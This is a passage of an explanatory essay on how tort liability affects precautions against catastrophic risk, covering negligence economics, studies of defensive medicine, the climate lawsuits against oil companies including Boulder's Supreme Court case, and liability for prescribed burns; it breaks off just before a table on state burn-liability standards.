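# Tort liability and catastrophic risk: when to add liability and when to remove it

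## How tort liability changes precautions

Tort law allows a person who has suffered harm to sue whoever caused it and collect money. It covers cases such as careless driving, botched surgery and defective products. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges built up case by case and legislatures now often amend. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes for it: compensating injured people, deterring harmful conduct and punishing those who wrongfully injure others.

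Deterrence is the purpose of tort liability that matters most for catastrophic risk, since after a large enough disaster there may be nobody able to compensate the victims. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to spend money on preventing it. But the same expectation can discourage work that makes disasters rarer but occasionally hurts someone. For example, a landowner might decide not to burn off dead brush, which would limit future wildfires, for fear of being held liable if the fire gets out of control. Economists use the term under-deterrence when liability is too weak to stop conduct whose harms exceed its benefits, and over-deterrence when liability stops conduct whose benefits to society exceed its harms.

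Lawmakers can add liability for risk creators, whose activity causes or worsens a danger, and remove it for risk mitigators, whose activity reduces a danger but may cause some harm in the process. Much of the political argument over tort has been about whether there is too much or too little liability overall. A separate question is which conduct should carry more liability and which should carry less. Answering it requires some understanding of how the prospect of a lawsuit affects people's decisions.

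### From lawsuit to precaution

Negligence is failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. The person suing (the plaintiff) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually limits liability to harms the defendant could have foreseen. A plaintiff who proves all this can recover compensatory damages, a sum meant to make up for the loss.

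The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a row of barges broke loose in New York Harbor while a tug was working among them. One barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller punctured its hull, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. To decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended, Hand compared the burden of adequate precautions (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). The owner is liable if B < PL. Hand put no figures into the formula and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to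 bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Economists apply the same idea to each extra dollar of care. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), x is the cost of care and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care. Efficient care is the x that minimises x + p(x)L. At that level, one more dollar of care reduces the expected loss, p(x)L, by one dollar.

Suppose the landowner has decided to burn. The fire has a 2 percent chance of escaping and doing $1 million of damage to the neighbours, an expected harm of $20,000. The owner can hire a standby crew for $2,000, which would halve the chance of escape and so reduce the expected harm by $10,000. In Hand's formula, B is $2,000 and PL, the expected harm the crew would prevent, is $10,000, so reasonable care requires hiring the crew. An owner liable for negligence will do so, because spending $2,000 removes the threat of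 having to pay damages. An owner who could never be sued has no financial reason to hire the crew.

Strict liability, which makes defendants liable for harm they cause even if they were careful, also leads the owner to hire the crew. The owner still pays for every escape, but the crew halves the number of escapes, which saves $10,000, more than the $2,000 the crew costs. Courts apply strict liability to sellers of defective products, among others. In those cases, the plaintiff must prove the defect and the injury it caused, but doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless.

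Gross negligence is one of the most lenient liability standards. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025), an instruction for juries, defines it as taking no care at all, or as an extreme departure from reasonable care. It is harder to prove than ordinary negligence, so a law that limits liability to gross negligence protects a good deal of carelessness. It is hard to predict whether a missing $2,000 crew would count as an extreme departure.

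Punitive damages are money awarded beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. They have a moral rationale and an economic one. Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* illustrates the economic rationale with a maker of defective bolts. If investigators trace only one in five of the resulting accidents to the bolts, the maker will spend too little on preventing defects unless it expects to pay five times the damage for each accident they trace.

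An immunity bars a class of claims against a class of defendants, while a safe harbour protects only defendants who meet stated conditions. Congress has passed many such laws, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) lists over a dozen. One shields people who donate food to nonprofit organisations from suits over injuries the food causes, with some exceptions. According to the service, these laws can encourage risky but socially desirable activity, but they can also leave injured people without compensation and weaken the deterrent to carelessness.

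### When the loss is bigger than the defendant

The landowner expected to pay in full for any harm, and so took care. Shavell's paper is about defendants who cannot pay in full, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, and would lose no more if the harm were ten times larger. Shavell's other example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. If the possible loss were $5 billion, the utility could pay only two cents for each dollar of harm. It might therefore build a plant that it should not build, and then spend too little on safety.

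Negligence can still induce precautions when an owner has too few assets for strict liability to do so. If the owner in the brush fire example has only $150,000, hiring the crew under strict liability lowers the chance of losing that sum from 2 percent to 1 percent. This is worth $1,500, less than the $2,000 the crew costs, so the owner doesn't hire it. Under negligence, an owner who hires the crew isn't liable, so hiring it removes the whole 2 percent chance. This is worth $3,000, so the owner hires the crew. Below $100,000 in assets, neither rule leads the owner to hire it. Shavell proves more generally that as assets fall, care under strict liability declines gradually, while care under negligence stays at the efficient level for longer and then drops.

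Insurance could cover the damages that judgment-proof people cannot pay, but they have little reason to buy it. The person with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend 70 percent of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. The state can require insurance, or a minimum level of assets, as a condition of doing business. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements can improve decisions but may exclude some parties with few assets whose activity was worthwhile. Compulsory insurance also weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is. For example, an insurer can check for a sprinkler system more easily than it can check how well a utility trains its operators.

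Another difficulty is that courts award damages after the harm, so liability prevents harm only if people expect it beforehand. Asbestos firms that operated before anyone had identified the health risks expected no claims and had, as Justia notes, no specific incentive to take precautions. With ordinary accidents, people learn over time from early lawsuits what they could be liable for. A catastrophe that happens only once leaves no earlier lawsuits to learn from, and one severe enough to destroy insurers and courts would never lead to a judgment.

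A plaintiff must also prove that the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's breach, which is hard when thousands of parties contributed to the danger or when the disaster destroyed the evidence. The multiplier from the bolt example could in principle make up for the cases that nobody manages to prove, but in a catastrophe the defendant could not pay even the original damages.

### Paying for the harm and not for the prevention

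So far the landowner's decision to burn has been fixed, but now suppose the owner can choose whether to burn. The burn costs $10,000 and cuts expected wildfire losses by $100,000, of which only $15,000 would fall on the owner's own land. The other $85,000 is an external benefit, a gain that goes to people other than the person who pays for the activity. Suppose also that the owner can pay any judgment, and that an owner who does nothing owes nothing if a wildfire later crosses the property.

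If we count everyone's gains and losses, burning with the crew is worth $78,000, which is the $100,000 saving minus $12,000 in costs and $10,000 in remaining expected harm to neighbours. Burning without the crew is worth $70,000. The owner's own gains and losses are quite different from these totals.

| Rule | Owner's result, burning with the crew | Owner's result, burning without it | What the owner does | Gain to everyone |
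|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | −$7,000 | −$15,000 | Does not burn | $0 |
| No liability | $3,000 | $5,000 | Burns without the crew | $70,000 |
| Negligence, no court error | $3,000 | −$15,000 | Burns with the crew | $78,000 |
| Negligence plus $4,000 of legal cost and error | −$1,000 | −$15,000 or worse | Does not burn | $0 |

The main advantage of applying strict liability to risk creators is that it makes them count the harm that remains after they have taken care. A utility that must pay for every accident has to consider whether the plant is worth building at all. The owner, however, is a mitigator who pays for all the harm the burn does and collects less than a sixth of the good, so strict liability stops a project worth $78,000. A payment of more than $7,000 would make the burn worthwhile for the owner, but the neighbours have no duty to pay, and each would rather somebody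 else did.

A negligence rule applied without error leads to the right result because a careful owner doesn't have to pay for the last $10,000 of harm. But the owner's margin is only $3,000, so an expected cost of $4,000 from legal fees and the risk that a court wrongly finds fault would eliminate it.

Hand's formula can itself lead to error, because the verdict can depend on whose losses the court counts in B, the burden of the precaution. If the precaution is not burning at all, giving up a careful burn costs the owner $3,000. That is less than the $10,000 of expected harm, so the burn looks negligent. If the court also counts the burn's benefits to people outside the case, B is $88,000 and the burn looks plainly reasonable.

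When courts make mistakes, abolishing the owner's liability yields a net benefit of $70,000 and keeping it yields none, even though without liability the owner skips a worthwhile precaution. The ranking would reverse if a careless burn did more than $90,000 of expected harm, because not burning at all would then be better. Abolishing liability also leaves the loss with the neighbour whose barn burns down, who may not be among those the burn protected.

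Anyone who takes control of a natural danger to reduce it takes on liability that did not exist while the danger was left alone. Green (1992), in *Tort Law, Deterrence, and Innovation*, observes that tort law had little to do with natural risks, and that technology has steadily shifted risks from nature to human control. Kidney dialysis machines, for example, kept many patients alive but created new ways for an operator to hurt them. A death caused by a badly run machine can lead to a lawsuit, whereas there is no one to sue when a patient dies of untreated kidney disease.

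### Does liability make anyone safer?

All of this assumes that people respond to the prospect of paying damages, but the evidence that they do is surprisingly weak. *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (Cardi, Penfield and Yoon, 2012) reports an experiment in which students read descriptions of risky behaviour with randomly varied legal rules. Possible criminal sanctions had a large effect on the students' stated willingness to take the risk, while possible tort liability had no significant effect. Students' survey answers are weak evidence about what a corporation with a legal department will do, but they are a reason not to take deterrence for granted.

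Real changes in the law offer a better test. From the 1970s, various places adopted no-fault car insurance, which lowered the cost of driving negligently. If tort deters, accidents should have risen. In a 2015 review of this work for Jotwell, the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked increase in road deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, while others, using data from American states and better statistics, found no effect. *Does Tort Deter?* (2021), by Van Rooij and Brownlee, examined the main reviews of research on many kinds of liability. It found no conclusive evidence on whether tort deters in any field except the liability of company directors to shareholders.

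The effect of product liability seems to depend on how much liability firms face. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), the economist Viscusi describes his research with Michael Moore on firms' liability costs and their spending on research and development. At low levels, higher liability costs were associated with more research spending. At very high levels, they were associated with less, and firms withdrew products or did not introduce them. Viscusi also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked several liability-cutting reforms to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor accidents, between 1981 and 2000. Both results are correlations, and Viscusi acknowledges that causality is hard to determine for research spending.

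If it is doubtful that liability deters carelessness, compensating victims is a weak alternative justification for it. By Justia's figures, victims who file claims receive 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on the tort system, and the rest goes to lawyers and insurance expenses. These studies also measure responses to frequent lawsuits, where liability presumably sends the strongest signal, and none of them involves a rare and enormous loss.

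### Defensive medicine

Researchers have tried to measure over-deterrence for longest among doctors, who practice "defensive medicine" when they change the care they give to avoid lawsuits. Positive defensive medicine means adding tests and procedures of little use to the patient. Negative defensive medicine means avoiding risky procedures or risky patients, which is more similar to the landowner's decision to stop burning.

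*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) estimated how malpractice liability affects medical spending. It covered all elderly patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, a period when many states were limiting malpractice suits. Reforms that directly reduced liability pressure lowered medical spending by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had presumably been providing the extra care to protect themselves from lawsuits.

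Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman (summarised in the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*) reproduced a drop of similar size using controls like those in the original study, but it shrank to nearly zero when they added more controls. In nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005, they found no significant change in hospital spending and a 4 to 5 percent rise in spending directed by physicians. One explanation for the rise is that doctors who had been avoiding risky treatment began to offer it. But Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black found that stents, bypass surgery and similar heart procedures did not increase after caps and probably decreased, which weakens that explanation.

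The cleanest comparison comes from the armed forces. Active-duty personnel treated at military hospitals cannot sue over their care, but other patients there can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) estimated the effect of this immunity using closures of base hospitals, which moved patients to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. Immunity lowered inpatient spending by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. That estimate is close to the bottom of the 1996 range, and the study's design is much less open to the objection that states that reform their liability laws differ from states that don't.

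Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, assess more than 100 pieces of evidence. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce the use of care without making patients worse off, which implies that some of that care was defensive. (The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in the answer, supported the research.) But the individual findings are mixed. Those on diagnostic tests, the standard example of defensive care, conflict. For childbirth, they count ten results showing less intensive treatment after reform, ten showing more, and thirty showing no detectable change. Caps also increase the supply of doctors in some circumstances, which is more informative for mitigators. One study found an increase in high-risk specialties but none in low-risk ones, as one would expect if fear of lawsuits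 had been keeping doctors out of the riskiest work.

Researchers still disagree about whether patients are harmed when liability falls. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found more preventable injuries in hospitals after states capped damages. An earlier version of the paper, which Engstrom reviewed, compared five such states with 26 others and put the increase at 10 to 15 percent. The increase built up gradually and did not show in death rates, so studies that counted deaths soon after a reform could have missed it. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the literature and found that most studies showed no link between liability risk and quality. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that pooling subtle legal reforms with measures such as claims and premiums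 may have biased the review towards finding no link.

A weak link between liability and precautions would not be surprising in medicine. Engstrom notes that only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, that most doctors carry insurance, and that a doctor's premium seldom depends on the doctor's own record. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Tort Reform*, which opposes special immunities, cites a higher figure, one in eight potentially valid claims, and argues that the problem with tort is that too few victims use it. On either figure, careless doctors rarely pay for their own mistakes, so the results from medicine may not apply to defendants who would.

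Precautions may also depend less on the size of the payment than on the standard of care a court applies. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) distinguished reforms that cap damages from reforms that change this standard. They detected no decline in quality from caps, but quality appeared to improve where the law began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard.

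## Suits over rising seas and three tests for catastrophe litigation

Malpractice reforms usually raise or lower liability for a whole profession at once. *Litigating Catastrophe* (Leach, 2022), published in the *California Law Review*, takes a more selective approach to risks that could seriously damage human well-being around the world. It argues that lawsuits reduce some of these risks and worsen others, and concludes that tort law should keep adding liabilities where they help, but that "it should also evolve by subtracting."

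Leach proposes three tests for telling helpful lawsuits from harmful ones. One is whether the government already has a scheme for dealing with the risk. If not, a lawsuit may be the only way to make a company pay for the danger it creates. When a scheme exists, a lawsuit can add less, and a suit against the government itself may hamper the scheme.

Another test is whether the defendant creates the risk or mitigates it, because a suit against a mitigator may discourage mitigation. Leach sees no such danger in suits against risk creators.

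Leach also considers whether the suit targets the risk's "ultimate cause", a term he borrows from evolutionary biology. A spark from a train may be the immediate cause of a wildfire, but lightning could have started the same fire a week or a decade later. The ultimate causes are a warming climate and a forest full of dead wood. Leach suggests using this test to break ties when the others conflict.

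His main examples are suits against the US Forest Service over deliberate burns that got out of control, where he considers liability harmful, and suits against oil companies over rising seas, where he considers it helpful.

### Cities and states against the oil companies

American cities, counties and states have been suing oil companies over climate change since about 2017. They generally allege that the companies have known since the mid-1960s that their products were very likely changing the climate, but kept expanding production, warned nobody, and paid think tanks, scientists and politicians to spread doubt. According to Leach, Exxon alone spent $31 million between 1998 and 2014 on lobbying groups that distributed misinformation.

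San Francisco and Oakland sued BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell, blaming the companies' products for about 11 percent of the carbon dioxide released from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution. Both cities relied only on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. They asked the court to make the companies pay for sea walls and for raising low-lying buildings, and did not seek damages.

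Most of the other suits are broader. Some name dozens of coal, oil and gas companies, and they add claims such as negligence, trespass, defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs also seek compensation, punitive damages and the companies' profits. A few suits rely only on state consumer protection laws, which forbid businesses from misleading customers.

Leach thinks these suits pass all three tests. When he wrote, the United States had no legal framework for climate change as a whole and regulated greenhouse gases only piecemeal. The oil companies were creating the risk, so suing them would not discourage useful mitigation. And the suits concerned greenhouse gas emissions, the ultimate cause of the rising seas.

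### The cheapest cost avoider

To explain why the companies in particular should pay, Leach relies on the cheapest cost avoider principle, which the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff developed for strict liability. Under this principle, a court identifies the party best placed to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost and to act on that judgment, and makes that party pay for the accidents. The court doesn't have to make the judgment itself, as it would under Hand's formula.

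Suppose a brand of space heater sometimes starts fires. The manufacturer knows how often this happens and what a cut-off switch would cost, while buyers know neither. If the manufacturer has to pay for the fires, it will fit the switch whenever the switch costs less than the fires it would prevent, without a court having to compare the two costs.

Leach gives several reasons for regarding the oil companies as the cheapest cost avoiders. They know more than their customers about the risks of fossil fuels and, according to the complaints, hid what they knew. They can also spread the cost among shareholders and customers. People who live on low ground can do little to avoid floods or insure against them, and would find it very hard to pool their money and pay the companies to produce less. If the companies don't pay, local governments will have to, and they will probably build too few defences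 because their budgets are limited.

These are good reasons to think that the companies had the best information, but the principle also requires that the party be able to act on it. Most emissions occur when customers burn the fuel, and drivers and airlines decide how much to burn. If one company sells less, its competitors may sell more. A carbon tax would reach every seller and buyer, so the government is arguably the party best placed to reduce emissions. Leach would presumably answer that the government has failed to act, and that the companies are the best placed of the remaining parties.

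Leach expects the suits to have political effects too, even if they fail in court. A case that takes years keeps a risk in public view much longer than a news story does, and a judge who dismisses it may still prompt legislators to act. As evidence, he notes that six senators submitted a brief in Baltimore's suit against BP. He also suggests that the suits may have made oil companies more receptive to a carbon tax, but calls this "pure conjecture."

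### Boulder's case in the Supreme Court

None of these cases had gone to trial by September 2026, according to a guide by law professors on the blog Legal Planet. Most of the dispute has been over whether state courts may hear them. In *American Electric Power Co. v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act bars nuisance claims over greenhouse gases under federal common law, the small body of judge-made law that federal courts apply. Plaintiffs have therefore mostly sued in state courts under state law. New York City sued in federal court and lost in 2021, when an appeals court applied the 2011 ruling to its claims.

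The leading case now comes from Colorado, a landlocked state. In 2018 the city of Boulder and Boulder County sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, for the past and future costs of heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods. Their claims include nuisance, trespass, conspiracy and breach of Colorado's consumer protection law. In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 5–2 that the case could proceed, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision.

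The companies argue that federal law preempts, or overrides, the state law behind Boulder's claims. They say that federal common law once governed pollution that crosses state borders, that the Clean Air Act has replaced that common law, and that the Act gives local governments no right to sue. The trial judge in Boulder observed that this would leave the plaintiffs "without legal recourse," according to the Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2025). The companies also argue that the structure of the Constitution prevents a state from applying its law to emissions elsewhere.

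Alejandro Camacho, a professor who co-wrote the Legal Planet guide, finds the case for preemption weak. Clauses in the Clean Air Act preserve state authority and common law rights, and nothing in the Act expressly bars tort suits. Camacho also points to *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, even though federal regulation occupied the field of nuclear safety.

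The Court heard the case on October 5, 2026. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several justices seemed sceptical of the constitutional argument. Chief Justice Roberts noted that people can often sue in their own state over harm from conduct elsewhere. But Justice Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution from other states. Several justices also asked whether the Court could hear the case yet, since no Colorado court had reached a final judgment.

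The Court had not ruled by mid-October, and CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026) says a ruling is likely before the summer of 2027. A broad ruling for the companies would end Boulder's suit and several dozen others. A narrower one might stop Colorado from applying its law to emissions in other states but let the claims about deception within Colorado proceed. If the Court decides it has no jurisdiction or splits 4–4, the case will go back to Colorado and continue. A tie is possible because Justice Alito, who owns oil company stock, did not take part.

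Even if Boulder wins, other suits may fail on other grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Plaintiffs Push New Cases Forward Despite Year of Losses* (2026) reports that state judges in Maryland, Pennsylvania and South Carolina dismissed several in 2025, largely because the plaintiffs could not attribute their harms to emissions within the state. In February 2026 a North Carolina judge dismissed a town's suit against Duke Energy, an electric utility, ruling that the case would force a jury into "utter conjecture," according to Law360's *State Climate Change Tort Tracker*.

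### Who caused the damage?

These rulings reflect an old worry about climate suits. The legal scholar Douglas Kysar, whom Leach quotes, wrote that tort law assumes that A directly and exclusively injures B. Greenhouse gases come from billions of sources and cause damage decades later, which Kysar said makes "both all of us and none of us responsible."

The ordinary test of causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the five companies that San Francisco sued had never sold any fuel, and nobody had replaced them, 89 percent of the emissions would have remained. The sea would still have risen, though by less. A court could make the companies pay 11 percent of the cost of a sea wall, but the city might have needed a wall anyway, and someone would have to work out how much of its height was due to the companies.

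A claim of deception is harder because the plaintiff has to show what would have happened if the companies had been honest, including how much less fuel people would have bought and whether governments would have acted sooner. Leach believes the misinformation may have delayed action by decades. This is plausible but difficult to turn into a sum of money.

Better science can help plaintiffs link a particular fire or flood to warming, but they must still link the warming to what the defendant companies did wrong. Leach wrote in 2022 that researchers could not yet attribute wildfires to climate change with high confidence, so he doubted that plaintiffs could recover for them. In Boulder's case, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has pointed the Court to a recent National Academies of Sciences report on how well scientists can now attribute extreme events to climate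 change.

### Would the suits reduce emissions?

If plaintiffs overcome all these obstacles, the suits would pay for sea walls, which would make coastal cities safer. But it isn't clear how much the suits would reduce the underlying risk.

One difficulty is that most of the emissions at issue are in the past. If a court orders a company to pay $1 billion for the oil it sold between 1965 and 2015, the company owes that amount however much oil it sells next year. The order affects future sales only if the company expects to be liable for those too. A company that expects to owe $10 for each new barrel has a reason to raise its price or sell less, much as it would under a carbon tax.

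The size of the harm is also a problem. Leach cites an estimate that damage to the world's coasts from rising seas will cost $14 trillion to $100 trillion a year. Eleven percent of the lower figure is about $1.5 trillion a year, or roughly $300 billion for each of the five companies. They could not pay such sums for long, so they would be judgment-proof for most of the damage. Leach thinks bankruptcy is unlikely because the companies would rather agree to a general settlement. But a settlement they could afford would cover only a small part of the harm and deter them correspondingly less.

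State of the Planet's *New Toolkit Models Climate Litigation Risk*, which describes a report from Columbia University's Sabin Center, suggests that if insurers charged companies for the risk of climate suits, emitters would start to pay before any plaintiff had won. But premiums will not reflect that risk if insurers exclude claims over emissions from new policies, which the article acknowledges they can do fairly easily.

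The incentives also depend on what the companies are liable for. A company can avoid liability for deception by describing the dangers of its products honestly, and still sell as much as before. Plaintiffs have been emphasising deception, partly to avoid preemption. Boulder's lawyer told the Supreme Court, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers." A suit over deception alone is more likely to survive, but it does less to target emissions, and Leach said that these suits address the ultimate cause because they target emissions. Liability for deception could still be useful for other catastrophic risks, by discouraging companies from hiding what they know about a danger.

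Exxon and Suncor argue that courts are the wrong place to decide such matters and that letting Boulder's case go ahead will set a precedent for juries to make energy policy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected this description. It held that Boulder's claims "seek compensation for allegedly tortious conduct" and do not seek to regulate emissions, as quoted in *Boulder and Exxon's Coming Supreme Court Clash Explained* from the Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns in support of the suits. Camacho adds that a damages award sets no standard that binds anyone outside the case. If every deterrent effect counted as regulation, no state tort claim could exist alongside a federal programme.

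Camacho's answer works well against preemption, but it doesn't remove the underlying worry. Leach values the suits partly because he expects them to change what oil companies do. If they succeed on a large scale, they will affect fuel prices across the country, but a jury in Boulder hears mainly about Boulder's losses. A legislature could weigh those losses against higher fuel prices, but Leach thinks the suits are needed because legislatures have not done so.

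Some of the legislative responses to the suits are the opposite of what Leach hoped for. Barry and Tigre (2026) report in *Climate Litigation Updates (August 31, 2026)* that New Zealand has enacted a law to stop climate litigation. Inside Climate News (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress introduced bills in September 2026 to shield fossil fuel companies from climate suits. Both measures would remove liability from risk creators. Meanwhile, the US Environmental Protection Agency has rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act. The rescission strengthens Leach's claim that the government is failing to address the risk, but it also means that years of litigation have not produced the federal action he thought it might encourage.

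### Three tests from two case studies

Leach acknowledges that two case studies cannot settle when litigation reduces catastrophic risk. They also do little to show which test matters most, because all three tests favour the suits over rising seas and count against those over escaped burns. Cases where the tests give mixed results are harder to judge. Leach discusses one, in which the Justice Department sues companies that start wildfires, and finds no clear-cut answer.

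His view that the American suits make society safer was a prediction, because none of those he discusses had produced a judgment that might have changed an oil company's behaviour. The tests summarise his reasoning about deterrence, and the two cases illustrate that reasoning but do not confirm it.

The regulation test depends heavily on how much regulation is enough. Leach describes wildfire law as an "amalgam" of statutes, site-specific rules and court decisions, and counts it as a regulatory scheme. He calls American regulation of greenhouse gases piecemeal and counts it as a failure. Both judgments are defensible, but another lawyer could apply the same test and reach different ones. Regulation also doesn't always make liability unnecessary. A regulator may not know about a hazard that a company has discovered, and as *Silkwood* shows, courts have allowed large awards even in an industry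 as closely regulated as nuclear power. The test of whether a defendant creates or mitigates the risk also depends on judgment, since some firms do both.

The argument is most doubtful where it concerns mitigators. Leach holds that when liability might discourage them, "even a little overdeterrence is probably too much," because courts cannot calibrate deterrence perfectly. But abolishing liability doesn't calibrate it perfectly either, since mitigators then have no financial reason to be careful. In the example of the landowner and the brush fire, abolishing liability helped only if liability would otherwise have stopped the burn and a careless burn was not too dangerous.

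Leach's rule therefore makes sense only where mitigation prevents far more harm than careless mitigators would cause. That may well be true of a small burn that prevents an enormous fire. It is much less obvious for a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus to develop treatments. An escape could start the epidemic that the work was meant to prevent, so even slight under-deterrence could also be too dangerous.

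Removing liability also leaves victims to bear their own losses. Leach concedes that ending the government's liability for wildfires could leave people "with inadequate insurance, or destitute," and says he doesn't know the solution. He generally prefers insurance to lawsuits because it can compensate people without discouraging mitigation. But many people have too little insurance or none, and his argument gives no reason why those who do buy it should pay premiums to cover the side effects of work that protects everyone. Because his argument depends on what mitigators expect to pay, the government could compensate victims out of taxes without weakening it, provided the claims didn't make officials more reluctant to act.

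## Prescribed burning and liability for escaped fires

Leach's main example of a liability worth removing is liability for prescribed burns, fires that land managers light on purpose to clear fuel. States have had different liability rules for these burns for decades, so researchers have been able to compare the rules' effects.

### A century of putting fires out

For much of the twentieth century, the US Forest Service tried to put out every wildfire quickly. Under its "10 a.m. policy", crews aimed to extinguish each fire by 10 o'clock the next morning. Small fires had previously burned off dead wood and brush. Without them, this fuel accumulated, and the fires that crews failed to stop became larger and more destructive.

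Governments also discouraged deliberate burning, which Native Americans had long practiced. California had a law against the practice from 1850 to 1937, according to *Good Fire Act* (2026), a bill analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Emergency Management. The committee notes that 18 of the state's 20 most destructive fires occurred in the past decade. A warming climate is one cause. Leach reports that wildfires now burn twice as much land in an average year as in 1970. Over 30 percent of American homes stand in or near wild vegetation, which makes both wildfires and escaped burns more costly.

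A burn manager starts with a written plan, or prescription, which sets out the acceptable weather, the crew and equipment, and how the crew will light the fire. The crew prepares firebreaks and waits for a day that fits the plan. A broadcast burn spreads across the whole area and consumes brush and fallen wood. In a pile burn, the crew stacks the wood first and burns the stacks.

There is good evidence that regular fire limits later fires. *Legal barriers to effective ecosystem management* (Wonkka, Rogers and Kreuter, 2015) reviews the research and cites work in Yosemite National Park which found that fires were smallest and least severe where managers had let natural fires burn. Another study found that prescribed burning reduced the number and extent of wildfires in Australian eucalyptus forest.

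About 99 percent of prescribed burns stay within their planned boundaries, but the rest can do severe damage. In 2012, a spark from a burn in Colorado started the Lower North Fork Fire, which killed three people and destroyed $11.3 million of property. Smoke can also kill. In Florida in 2008, smoke from an escaped burn mixed with fog, and 70 vehicles collided.

### Suing the Forest Service

The federal government is normally immune from lawsuits, but the Federal Tort Claims Act waives part of that immunity. It lets people sue the United States over the negligence of its employees, and makes the government liable to the same extent as a private individual would be under state law. A major exception covers any "discretionary function," to keep courts from second-guessing public policy in damages suits. The exception applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused," so it can protect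 even a careless decision.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for the exception. First, the employee must have had a choice, which is not the case if a law or agency policy dictated exactly what to do. Second, the choice must have been a public policy decision, such as how to balance safety against cost.

Suppose lightning starts a fire in a national forest, and a supervisor sends the only available crew to the wrong ridge. No rule specified which ridge to defend, and the supervisor had to weigh homes, timber and the safety of the crew. The discretionary function exception probably applies even if the supervisor chose carelessly.

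Suppose a government crew's manual forbids lighting a prescribed burn when the wind exceeds 15 miles an hour, but the crew lights one in a wind of 20 and the fire escapes. The crew had no discretion under the manual, so the government can't rely on the discretionary function exception, the defence that usually defeats wildfire suits against it. The neighbours must still prove negligence and causation.

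Leach argues that this distinction creates perverse incentives. The Forest Service has detailed rules to keep prescribed burns safe, and those rules make it easier to sue over the burns. If the agency instead waits for a natural fire and fights it badly, it is usually immune. Leach compares this to encouraging a cancer doctor to wait until the disease has spread.

One answer is that liability would deter only irresponsible burns, because the Forest Service can avoid it by following its own rules, such as waiting for the wind to drop. Leach replies that officials will hesitate to burn at all because they know their employees will sometimes break the rules. The agency might also make its rules vaguer. If the manual merely told crews to consider the wind, a bad decision would be easier to defend as discretionary, but the burns would be more dangerous.

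Treating burning and firefighting alike would not satisfy Leach, because burners would still face some liability.

No one knows how much these suits discourage the Forest Service from burning. Leach wrote that he knew of no study of how liability affects the agency's burning. He relied on studies of private landowners and reasoned that the effect on the Forest Service is probably greater because the agency knows more about liability. But landowners who lose a lawsuit have to pay, whereas the Treasury pays for the Forest Service's mistakes. Leach acknowledged this but suspected that officials were still reluctant to burden their agency with liability.

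He also worries that damages will grow. The Justice Department has won large settlements from companies that start wildfires, including $102 million from the Union Pacific railroad, partly by arguing that the public had lost the enjoyment of pristine forests. Victims of an escaped federal burn could now make similar arguments against the government.

Federal agencies increased prescribed burning in the late 1990s despite the risk of being sued. Yoder (2005), in *Liability, regulation and endogenous risk*, reports that they burned about 900,000 acres of federal land in 1995 and 2.2 million in 1999. They might have burned more without liability, but other pressures evidently outweighed the threat of lawsuits.

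### Three standards for private burns

State law governs burns on private land, and states use three main liability standards. The table shows whether the burner has to pay for an escaped fire under each. "Reckless" here means grossly negligent.

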